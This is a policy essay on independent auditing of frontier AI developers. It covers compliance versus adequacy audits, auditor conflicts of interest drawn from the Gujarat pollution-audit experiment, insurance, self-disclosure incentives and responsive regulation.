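An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework (a compliance audit) or judge whether the framework is good enough to keep the danger acceptably low (an adequacy audit). The invented company would pass the first and fail the second if it kept every promise but had never promised to test split requests.

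The Illinois auditor checks compliance by comparing the company's conduct with the Act and the framework. The only recommendations the Act calls for are on how to comply better. California defines an audit similarly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which would have come closer to judging adequacy. The final definition omits them.

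Schwab objects that this rewards cautious drafting. New York, like Illinois, makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework, so a company that promises less runs less legal risk. A lawyer might advise the invented company to replace its limit of one leak in 100 with a promise to "consider the performance of our safeguards before release", which the managers could keep just by looking at the test results. A compulsory audit gives the company more reason to promise less, because a breach is more likely to be discovered.

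Fear of public embarrassment, the deterrent usually cited, gives companies some reason not to weaken their promises. Illinois requires a developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and California law has required frontier developers to post their frameworks on their websites since January 2026, so readers can compare the old text with the new. But embarrassment is a weak deterrent for a company that made vague promises from the start, or that changes its text when its competitors do.

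A better reply is that the problem is the criteria, not compliance checking. If lawmakers or a regulator set a minimum for what a framework must contain, such as a numerical limit on failures or a duty to test split requests, an auditor who checks compliance will also check that minimum. The company can then no longer avoid it by writing a weaker framework. This also keeps the decision about acceptable risk with public officials. A court would have trouble upholding a penalty based only on an auditor's opinion of what was safe enough.

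Compliance also matters, because an excellent framework does not protect anyone if the company ignores it. Schwab lists compliance among four things that outsiders should assess, along with the accuracy of the company's capability tests, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and the adequacy of the framework. She accepts that adequacy is the hardest to assess, and wants regulators to write minimum criteria.

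The remaining disagreement is about timing. Schwab wants the law to require adequacy assessments now and let the criteria follow, because regulators may never write criteria that nothing depends on. The Illinois legislature chose to let the standards develop first. Its law requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so the audits could become stricter as standards improve, but a company can comply by describing a half-hearted approach. As the Act stands, Schwab's objection is sound, and the audits will establish whether companies keep their commitments but do little to strengthen those commitments.

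The proposals under discussion in 2026 go further. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would judge whether safety protocols are rigorous enough, which they could not do consistently until someone defined an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. California's executive order raised the possibility of checking frameworks against standards that a credentialed auditor considers adequate, which would leave much of that decision to private auditors.

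The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, judging separately whether they have followed them and whether the measures still suit the risks. Each company carries out this review itself. But the AI Act also legally requires the company to reduce systemic risk, so if it concludes that its vague framework is good enough, the Commission can disagree and order it to do more.

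## Who chooses and pays the examiner, and does it change the findings?

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, and a company can usually switch auditors from one year to the next. If the invented company's auditor reports that one split request in 30 produces attack code, the managers may look for someone less thorough. That possibility might lead even an honest auditor to test fewer split requests or accept too easily that the leak is minor.

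In purely financial terms, it pays her to soften a finding if:

chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in future profit from a client, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the client will leave over a bad report. Reporting honestly then costs her $500,000 on average. If she softens the finding, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will expose her and she will lose $4 million in other business. That is an average cost of $200,000, so softening the finding is more profitable. If someone reliably rechecked one audit in five, the average cost of softening would rise to $800,000, and honesty would be more profitable. If a public body had assigned her to the company for a fixed fee, she would have little to lose by being honest, even without rechecks.

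Auditors also care about their reputations and about doing the job properly, so this calculation cannot predict how they will act. A field experiment in India measured auditors' actual behavior.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires a private firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and waste water. The firm reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board for two years to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

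Under the existing system, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently skipped some measurements. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

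The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things there:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not replace the auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
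- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors did not know this might happen. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined, calculated from the study's estimates.

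| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from the pool and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old one, many auditors had apparently made up figures that would not attract attention. For soot and other airborne particles, they reported that 73 per cent of factories were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

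Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned them to. The difference therefore does not simply reflect better auditors volunteering for the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with assigned auditors than at the comparison factories. A few very dirty comparison factories account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

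The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. These factories also had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result had serious consequences.

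Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay began to depend on accuracy, and auditors whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately even at factories that had chosen them. Both findings suggest that checking matters in addition to who pays, though neither is as reliable as the main experiment. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked, and rechecks would be a weak deterrent if factories could still reward auditors for leniency.

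By a tentative estimate, the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts over payment and leave fees to later guidelines.

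### Would the same reform work for AI?

The Gujarat colleges could detect a false reading because they measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same equipment. AI audits have no such standard measurement. Suppose an auditor finds two failures in 300 split requests and a second team finds six. If the true rate is four in 300, counts of two or fewer and of six or more would each occur by chance more than one time in five, so the difference is no evidence that the auditor hid anything. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests. Rechecks would work better for questions of fact, such as whether a log contains the tests the auditor said she had read.

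Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 34 to 42 firms taking part each year, while qualified AI auditors are scarce. A random draw from three or four qualified teams is still possible, but some may have advised the developer or be working for its competitor. A factory audit takes three days, but an AI auditor may need weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

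Having few auditors could make them more honest, since each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but add that even highly concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. AI auditors also have few clients. An auditor with six equal clients would lose a sixth of its work if one left, compared with a fifteenth for a Gujarat audit team with a full list of 15 factories.

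A credit rating is more like an AI audit than a smoke reading is, because it is a judgement about an uncertain risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Other differences between the agencies could explain some of this, but it is what one would expect if payment influenced judgement.

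The experiment tested only an auditor's financial dependence on a company. METR takes no payment for its assessments but still worries about whether companies will invite it to do more. Paying auditors from a central pool of fees would not remove that concern unless the law also guaranteed them access.

### The regulator's own conflicts

A regulator that helps companies usually does not need their fees, but it may be embarrassed to withdraw advice it has given them. In the invented case, officials suggested a filter that scans the whole conversation. If attack code still gets through, an official who reports the fault must also report that the regulator's suggested fix failed. South Korea's privacy commission is in a similar position when it checks services against plans it helped write.

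Regulators can also come to depend on developers' goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test unreleased models by invitation, so they could lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report. The clearest evidence that this dependence affects what examiners write comes from two non-government organizations, METR and Redwood. They admitted that it had influenced the wording of their Hugging Face report, though not its conclusions.

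Staff may also move between government and developers. Governments struggle to keep AI specialists, and developers are obvious employers for those who leave. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may be reluctant to offend it. One who used to work there may share its assumptions, though she also knows where to look for problems. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether these ties have made any test less strict, because a lenient judgement can look the same as an honest one. The problem is more obvious when a regulator lets a company's employees inspect on the regulator's behalf, as at Boeing.

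There is also evidence that regulators can resist such pressure. The ICO opened a formal investigation of X.AI, and it has imposed a compulsory audit on an organisation that had already agreed to a voluntary one. Gujarat's pollution board had cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of the factories in the year before the experiment, and it helped to run the experiment, which exposed the failure of its own audit system. But the state's High Court had ordered private audits because the board's inspections did not seem to be working.

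The ICO and the Gujarat board could both compel an examination, so neither relied entirely on being invited back. That probably made it easier for them to be strict. A testing institute without such powers faces more pressure to be lenient, even if its staff are just as honest.

### Which remedies work?

Public assignment of auditors has the best evidence, though it was tested only as part of the Gujarat package. The public body assigning them would need to know which auditors were competent, and California's register could help. The developer would also need some right to object, for example if the auditor had close ties to a competitor. An arbitrator should decide such objections, because a company that could reject one auditor after another would still be choosing its own.

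If developers paid audit fees into a shared pool, they could not reward or punish an auditor through payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. If contributions were voluntary, a large developer could threaten to withdraw from the fund after a critical report, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

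Philanthropic donations could add to the pool, but donors have interests too. AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI audits, has received money from an organisation that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, from the AI Underwriting Company, and from current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). This doesn't show that the donors influenced its work, and the employees might well want stricter audits than their managers do.

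Rotating auditors looks like a weaker remedy. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a factory, and false reports were still common. An auditor who must leave one client still wants the next one to hear that she is easy to work with. Three former chairmen of the US financial markets regulator argued for compulsory rotation after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation could still prevent embedded evaluators from becoming too friendly with the developers hosting them, but it would replace them just as they became familiar with the developer's work.

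A cooling-off period stops an auditor from taking a job with a client for some time after the audit. This reduces the temptation to go easy on a prospective employer. It could also discourage specialists from becoming auditors, since only a handful of frontier developers could hire them afterwards. Paying auditors during the cooling-off period would help, but it would need a source of funding.

American law restricts the other services that financial auditors may sell to companies they audit, because a firm might overlook problems in the accounts to protect a larger consulting contract. The same concern would apply to Accenture, which owns one of Anthropic's evaluators, if it sought other work from Anthropic. A ban on selling other services to audited developers would be fairly simple to enforce, but it would not address the incentive created by the audit fee itself. It could also exclude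 from audits some of the people who know most about a developer's systems.

The Gujarat experiment more strongly supports having a body that audits the auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model that Brundage and colleagues suggest, can investigate auditors, fine them and decide who may audit public companies. An AI equivalent could pick finished audits at random and have another team repeat some of the work. It would need its own specialists and access to the developer's records. It would also need oversight, since Duflo and colleagues warn that the people rechecking audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

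Auditors could also be legally liable for careless work, but they would pay only if somebody discovered a fault they had missed and could prove that a careful auditor would have found it. Liability is a weak deterrent when the possible harm is far larger than the auditor's assets. An audit firm worth $20 million that contributes to a disaster costing $1 billion can pay at most 2 per cent of the damage. Fear of a lawsuit may also lead auditors to write vaguer conclusions.

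### California's independence rules

California's AB 1405 uses some of these remedies. CalMatters reproduces the rules that registered auditors must follow:

- An auditor may not examine a company if she has a financial, business, employment or other relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count.
- She may not evaluate a system or process that she materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
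- Nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The firm must use independent judgement and a competent team, and meet any further professional standards that the state agency adopts.

Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. IVOs must also report each year on funding relevant to their independence, according to Mondaq.

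The ban on auditing one's own work is sensible, and regulators could adopt it too. The ICO, for example, could have different officials check a repair from those who suggested it. The employment rule is much weaker than in earlier drafts, which barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an auditor can apply for a job with the client within days of signing the report. In 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly had tried to tighten the bill's limits on movement between auditors and clients.

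The main conflict of interest remains because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Many of Gujarat's auditors could probably have met California's rules on outside interests. Wanting a factory's business the next year was reason enough for them to give it a false report, even without owning shares or having a job there. California forbids biased judgement, but Gujarat also forbade false reports, and auditors gave them anyway.

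The state agency may investigate when someone reports an auditor, but the law does not require random rechecks. A developer is unlikely to complain about a flattering audit. The auditor's staff might, and the law protects them if they do. This reliance on complaints matters less in California, where hiring an auditor is voluntary, than it would in Illinois. It would matter more if California made audits compulsory and kept the same rules.

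### Private regulators that compete for developers

Some proposals would let developers choose their examiner but try to make that choice harmless. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. The government would set the outcomes, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them. These regulators could set rules, monitor companies and penalise violations. They would compete for clients, but the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

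Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and officials often lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets private companies decide how much risk the public should bear. A regulatory market would keep that decision with elected governments and give private regulators a reason to invent better methods of supervision. One might, for example, build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and tests the AI systems that handle them. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers. He and Hadfield say the model will not suit every situation.

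In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court but not shield them entirely. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs under such schemes. Verifiers that compete for developers' business have a financial reason to be lenient.

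Hadfield and Clark's answer is that the government would judge private regulators by their outcomes. This could work for card fraud, where a bad regulator's clients would soon have visibly worse figures. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose that a strict regulator's clients each have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, and a lenient one's have a 2 per cent chance. Each regulator has five clients for ten years, or 50 client-years. The chances of a clean record, if the years are independent, are:

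strict: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

lenient: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The lenient regulator would have no catastrophes more than a third of the time, and the strict one would have at least one almost 40 per cent of the time. A government that judged them by these outcomes could easily withdraw the wrong licence. The government could instead measure more frequent events, such as attack code getting past a filter, but then it would need much of the technical expertise that the market was meant to supply.

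Fathom, the non-profit that turned a related idea into model legislation, partly accepts the point about competition. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, but that a competitive market fits voluntary verification more naturally. A government could keep the licensed private regulators but assign them to developers itself. This would remove some of the pressure to innovate that Hadfield and Clark hope for, though regulators could still compete to qualify for assignments.

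### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer may have to pay for a danger it underestimates, so it has a reason to examine the developer properly. Suppose an insurer covers the invented company for $1 billion and puts the chance of a full claim at 1 per cent a year. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If a better filter would halve the chance of a claim, the insurer could cut the annual premium by up to $5 million, giving the company a reason to install the filter.

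The Institute for Law and AI also explains that a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant protects the neighbours too but has no financial reason to consider that benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street does. In the same way, an insurer that covered several developers might pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, priced according to risk and based on the effective computing power used. If the fee depended only on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount of catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

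Insurance covers only what a company might have to pay, and the law may not make developers pay for much. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that American developers are generally liable only if they neglected an established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Trout therefore argues for strict liability, under which developers would pay even if they had not been careless. Without such a change, insurers could have little reason to investigate developers, even if insurance were compulsory.

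Insurers also lack the information to set a price. LawAI notes that early cyber insurers did not know how common cyberattacks were, because companies often kept quiet about them, and that attackers kept changing their methods. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' safeguards. A legal requirement to buy insurance would not help if no insurer wanted to sell it, and some insurers are already retreating from AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents.

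Competition could weaken insurers' judgement as well. A rival that wrongly put the chance of a disaster at 0.5 per cent a year could offer the invented company a cheaper policy and win its business. If the true chance were 1 per cent, the rival would wait a century on average for a disaster to reveal the mistake. The policy's limit would also cap the rival's losses. With a limit of $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster would cost the insurer no more than a $1 billion one.

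Insurance is unlikely to replace auditors, because insurers would still need somebody to examine the developer. An article in Fortune (2026) that supports the FRONTIER Act argues that insurers currently cannot price catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessments. If the insurer rather than the developer hired the auditor, the insurer would want to know about the split requests before setting the premium. But the auditor could find them only if the developer had to give her access, and an insurer can insist on access only while the developer cannot turn to a less demanding insurer.

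## Do organisations behave better when helped or when threatened?

An auditor does not have to search for a fault if the company reports it first. Suppose the invented company's testers know that split requests get past the filter, but nobody outside the company does. The managers can fix the filter and tell the regulator, or they can keep quiet and change nothing.

### When does it pay to own up?

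Let c be the cost of the repair and s the cost of disclosure, such as bad publicity. If the company hides the fault, the regulator finds out with probability p and imposes a penalty F. A company that cares only about money will disclose if:

pF > c + s

If repair costs $10 million, disclosure costs $2 million and the penalty is $100 million, disclosing and repairing the fault costs $12 million. Hiding it costs, on average, $100 million times p, the chance of discovery. The company therefore discloses if it puts p above 12 per cent.

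This assumes that the regulator does not penalise a company that owns up. The threshold changes if the regulator is less lenient, or if publicity does more or less damage.

| Leniency and publicity | Cost of owning up | Disclosure pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, modest publicity | $10m + $2m = $12m | 12% |
| No penalty, complete confidentiality | $10m | 10% |
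| No penalty, damaging publicity | $10m + $20m = $30m | 30% |
| A quarter of the penalty, modest publicity | $10m + $2m + $25m = $37m | 37% |
| The full penalty, modest publicity | $10m + $2m + $100m = $112m | Disclosure never pays |

More frequent audits raise the chance of discovery but don't change the threshold. If each audit has an 8 per cent chance of finding the fault, one audit is not enough to make the company disclose. Two are enough if their chances of finding it are independent, because the combined chance is then about 15 per cent (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15).

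The company could also fix the filter and tell nobody. It would then pay for the repair, and would pay a penalty only if someone later discovered the old fault. On the original figures, disclosure is cheaper than a quiet repair if the chance of discovery is above 2 per cent (s ÷ F). A regulator would much prefer a quiet repair to none, but other developers with the same kind of filter would not learn from it.

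The calculation leaves out companies that cannot disclose a fault because they have not found it. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about its training, apparently believing it was correct, and a request for details was enough to get it corrected.

The formula also leaves out reputation and conscience, which can make managers reluctant to hide a fault. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on Braithwaite's interviews and fieldwork with drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. Executives who had lived through public scandals cared about their reputations even when the scandal had not hurt profits. Some nursing home managers agreed to expensive changes in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. People tend to describe their own motives kindly, and Ayres and Braithwaite say that talk of responsibility often did not match what companies did. But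 the researchers also watched some managers comply when they had almost nothing to fear.

### Does fear of exposure stop companies looking?

The main argument for cooperation is that a company under threat will examine itself less frankly. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that a company that audits itself creates evidence against itself. An unhappy employee may report what the audit found, and a court can order even loyal ones to testify. In several well-known American cases, firms discovered that a practice they had thought harmless was causing illegal emissions. They told the regulator, which might never have noticed otherwise, and received large fines.

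Suppose that the filter does leak. If the company never tries split requests, the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of finding out. If it does try them, the chance rises to 20 per cent, because there is now a test log and several people know what is in it. With the same penalty of $100 million, the average costs are:

do not look: 0.05 × $100m = $5m

look, then hide the result: 0.20 × $100m = $20m

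look, then repair and disclose: $12m

The threat is strong enough to make the company disclose a fault it has found, but the company is better off not testing for one. A law requiring the test would change that, and so would a penalty of $300 million, because not testing would then cost the company $15 million on average.

Many American states tried confidentiality instead. By August 2001, according to a list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 25 states let companies keep environmental self-audits out of court, and 21 gave some immunity to companies that reported their own violations. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objected to "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back enforcement powers from states that went too far.

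The EPA offered leniency on stricter terms. Under its Audit Policy of 1995, revised in 2000, it divides a fine into two parts. One part removes whatever the company gained by breaking the law, and the company still pays it. The other part reflects how serious the violation was, and the EPA waives all of it if the company:

- found the violation through a systematic programme of self-auditing
- reported it within 21 days, before the government or anyone suing the company had prompted it
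- corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent another
- cooperated throughout

If the company found the violation some other way, the EPA waives 75 per cent of that part. It excludes repeated violations and any that caused or may cause serious harm.

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations companies reported under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA had found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the self-reported violations and 17 per cent of the others. In one group of 600 violations the EPA publicised, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines the EPA first proposed also suggest the self-reported violations were less serious.

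The calculation predicts this, because a missing form is easy to correct and does little harm to a company's reputation. Some of the gap arises because the policy excludes violations that may cause serious harm. The figures also leave out problems that companies found and repaired without telling anyone, so the policy may have done more good than they suggest. But leniency did not lead companies to report many serious faults to the regulator. An AI developer given the same offer might report a late document but not a fault in its filter.

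When NTIA consulted on AI accountability, insurers and software companies argued that organisations examine themselves less frankly under pressure to open up to outsiders. NTIA accepted that this pressure may make self-examination less rigorous, but still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

### Help first, then escalate

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, examines when a regulator and a company can safely trust each other. In his example of air pollution in California, the company can comply or evade, and the agency can be flexible or enforce every rule. For each of the four combinations, he gives the yearly cut in pollution and the company's yearly cost.

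| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Scholz estimated two of the cells from real cases, and the other two are hypothetical. In one district, a company and the agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, at a much lower cost. In another, a company fought the agency for years, then installed the smallest equipment the law allowed and ran it badly.

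If the two sides meet only once, the company saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other side does. They therefore end up with 75 tons and a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

If they expect to meet again, the agency can use a strategy called tit for tat. It starts out flexible, enforces strictly after the company evades, and becomes flexible again once the company complies. Scholz calls such enforcement "at once vengeful and forgiving". A company that evades once saves $1 million. To get back on good terms, it must then comply for a round while the agency is strict, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. If q is the chance that the agency notices, and d is how much the company values a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now, evasion does not pay as long as:

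q × d × 2 > 1

A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents will comply only if the agency would notice evasion more than about 56 per cent of the time. Even a friendly regulator therefore needs good information about what the company is doing.

Cooperation helps most where nobody can write the right behaviour into a rule in advance. An inspector who enforces every regulation in a factory may miss a more serious danger that no regulation covers, and may annoy the managers enough that they don't point it out. Similarly, a rulebook written before anyone thought of split requests would not cover them, and the testers who could point this out work for the company.

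Ayres and Braithwaite also recommend tit for tat, but for a different reason. They think managers sometimes act to make money and sometimes because they want to do the right thing. If the regulator relies only on persuasion, managers who care mostly about money will exploit it. If it relies mostly on punishment, managers who were already trying will feel insulted and stop making the effort. A regulator usually cannot tell in advance which kind of manager it has, so it should begin with persuasion and then respond to how the company behaves. Persuasion also costs less than punishment, and they point out that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines.

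Ayres and Braithwaite call their approach responsive regulation, and its central device is an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with its mildest measure, moves up only if the company does not respond, and comes back down when the company cooperates. For an AI developer, the steps might be advice, a written warning, a compulsory examination, a fine and an order to withdraw the model. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the measures at the top, the less often the regulator will need them, because companies will settle matters at the lower levels.

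This works only if companies believe the regulator would use those measures. If a company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that officials would impose a $100 million penalty, the expected cost to the company is $5 million. A $20 million penalty that it is sure they would impose has an expected cost four times as high. If a regulator has nothing between friendly advice and a ban on a company's main product, companies may not believe it would impose the ban.

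Rechtschaffen (2000) favours a similar mixture but would keep deterrence as the basis of environmental enforcement, adding more help with compliance, more flexibility and compulsory disclosure.

Responsive regulation also includes what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, which closely resembles the new American AI laws. Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the authority enforces them if the company does not. California, New York and Illinois enforce developers' own safety frameworks, but they omit the approval step, which would stop a company from writing itself easy rules.

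### What happened after inspections

The best evidence that inspections reduce harm comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected, from 1996 to 2006. The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the others, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, and 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others.

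Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway. A simple comparison would credit inspections with that fall. The study is still not quite a randomised trial. According to a Department of Labor review, the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they chose a comparison group by matching industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The review rates the evidence as moderate and says that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

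The study compares inspection with no inspection, so it does not show whether threats work better than help. Levine (2012) told Congress that the study had not covered consultations or voluntary programmes. He also accepted that inspections may have worked because firms fixed the violations inspectors cited, learned from the inspectors, or paid more attention to safety afterwards. Of these, only fixing cited violations depends much on fear of a penalty.

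His testimony also explains why the researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, which makes injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. A similar rise in reported AI incidents after the first audits might mean only that developers had started recording them.

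### Companies that confessed

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied companies that reported their own violations under the EPA's Audit Policy and promised to police themselves. These companies afterwards broke fewer rules and performed better on environmental measures. Meanwhile, regulators shifted enforcement towards companies that had not reported themselves, and Toffel and Short conclude that the self-reporting companies deserved the reduced scrutiny.

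This is more encouraging than the finding that most self-reported violations concerned paperwork. Both can be true, because a company that carefully reports missing forms may also be careful about its emissions. But companies chose whether to report their violations, and those that did may have been about to improve anyway. An earlier version of the study found fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution at facilities that had promised to police themselves. The evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records, and the study found no such effect at those with poor records. A regulator that reduces scrutiny after every self-report would therefore make its worst mistakes with the companies that most need watching.

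Many companies seem to have confessed out of fear. In a 2007 version of their paper, Toffel and Short reported that companies were most likely to come forward when they feared discovery, for instance after a recent inspection. The Audit Policy is therefore poor evidence that leniency works on its own, because the companies that used it also faced ordinary inspections.

Short's related research looked at whether companies kept their promises to police themselves. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports that, among hundreds of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, those that made this promise complied better, but only under certain conditions. Monitoring the facilities worked better than warning them. This fits the tit-for-tat calculation, in which even a severe penalty has little effect if the regulator is unlikely to notice a breach.

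### A promise with no penalty

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of self-assessment with neither penalties nor outside checks. The main American trade association set it up in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study it had never expelled a member for falling short.

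King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and type. Members of the industry's self-regulation programme were dirtier than similar companies when it began, and then improved more slowly than companies outside it.

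The finding that members improved more slowly than other companies is less certain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not help members improve faster. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look successful.

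They suggest that membership in Responsible Care may have acted as a smoke screen. A company could cite it after an accident as proof of good intentions, whether or not it had changed anything. An AI developer that signs a voluntary accord could do the same.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power. The nuclear industry's own safety institute inspected power plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The threat of regulation may not explain all of its success, because the nuclear industry also had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they faced less competition.

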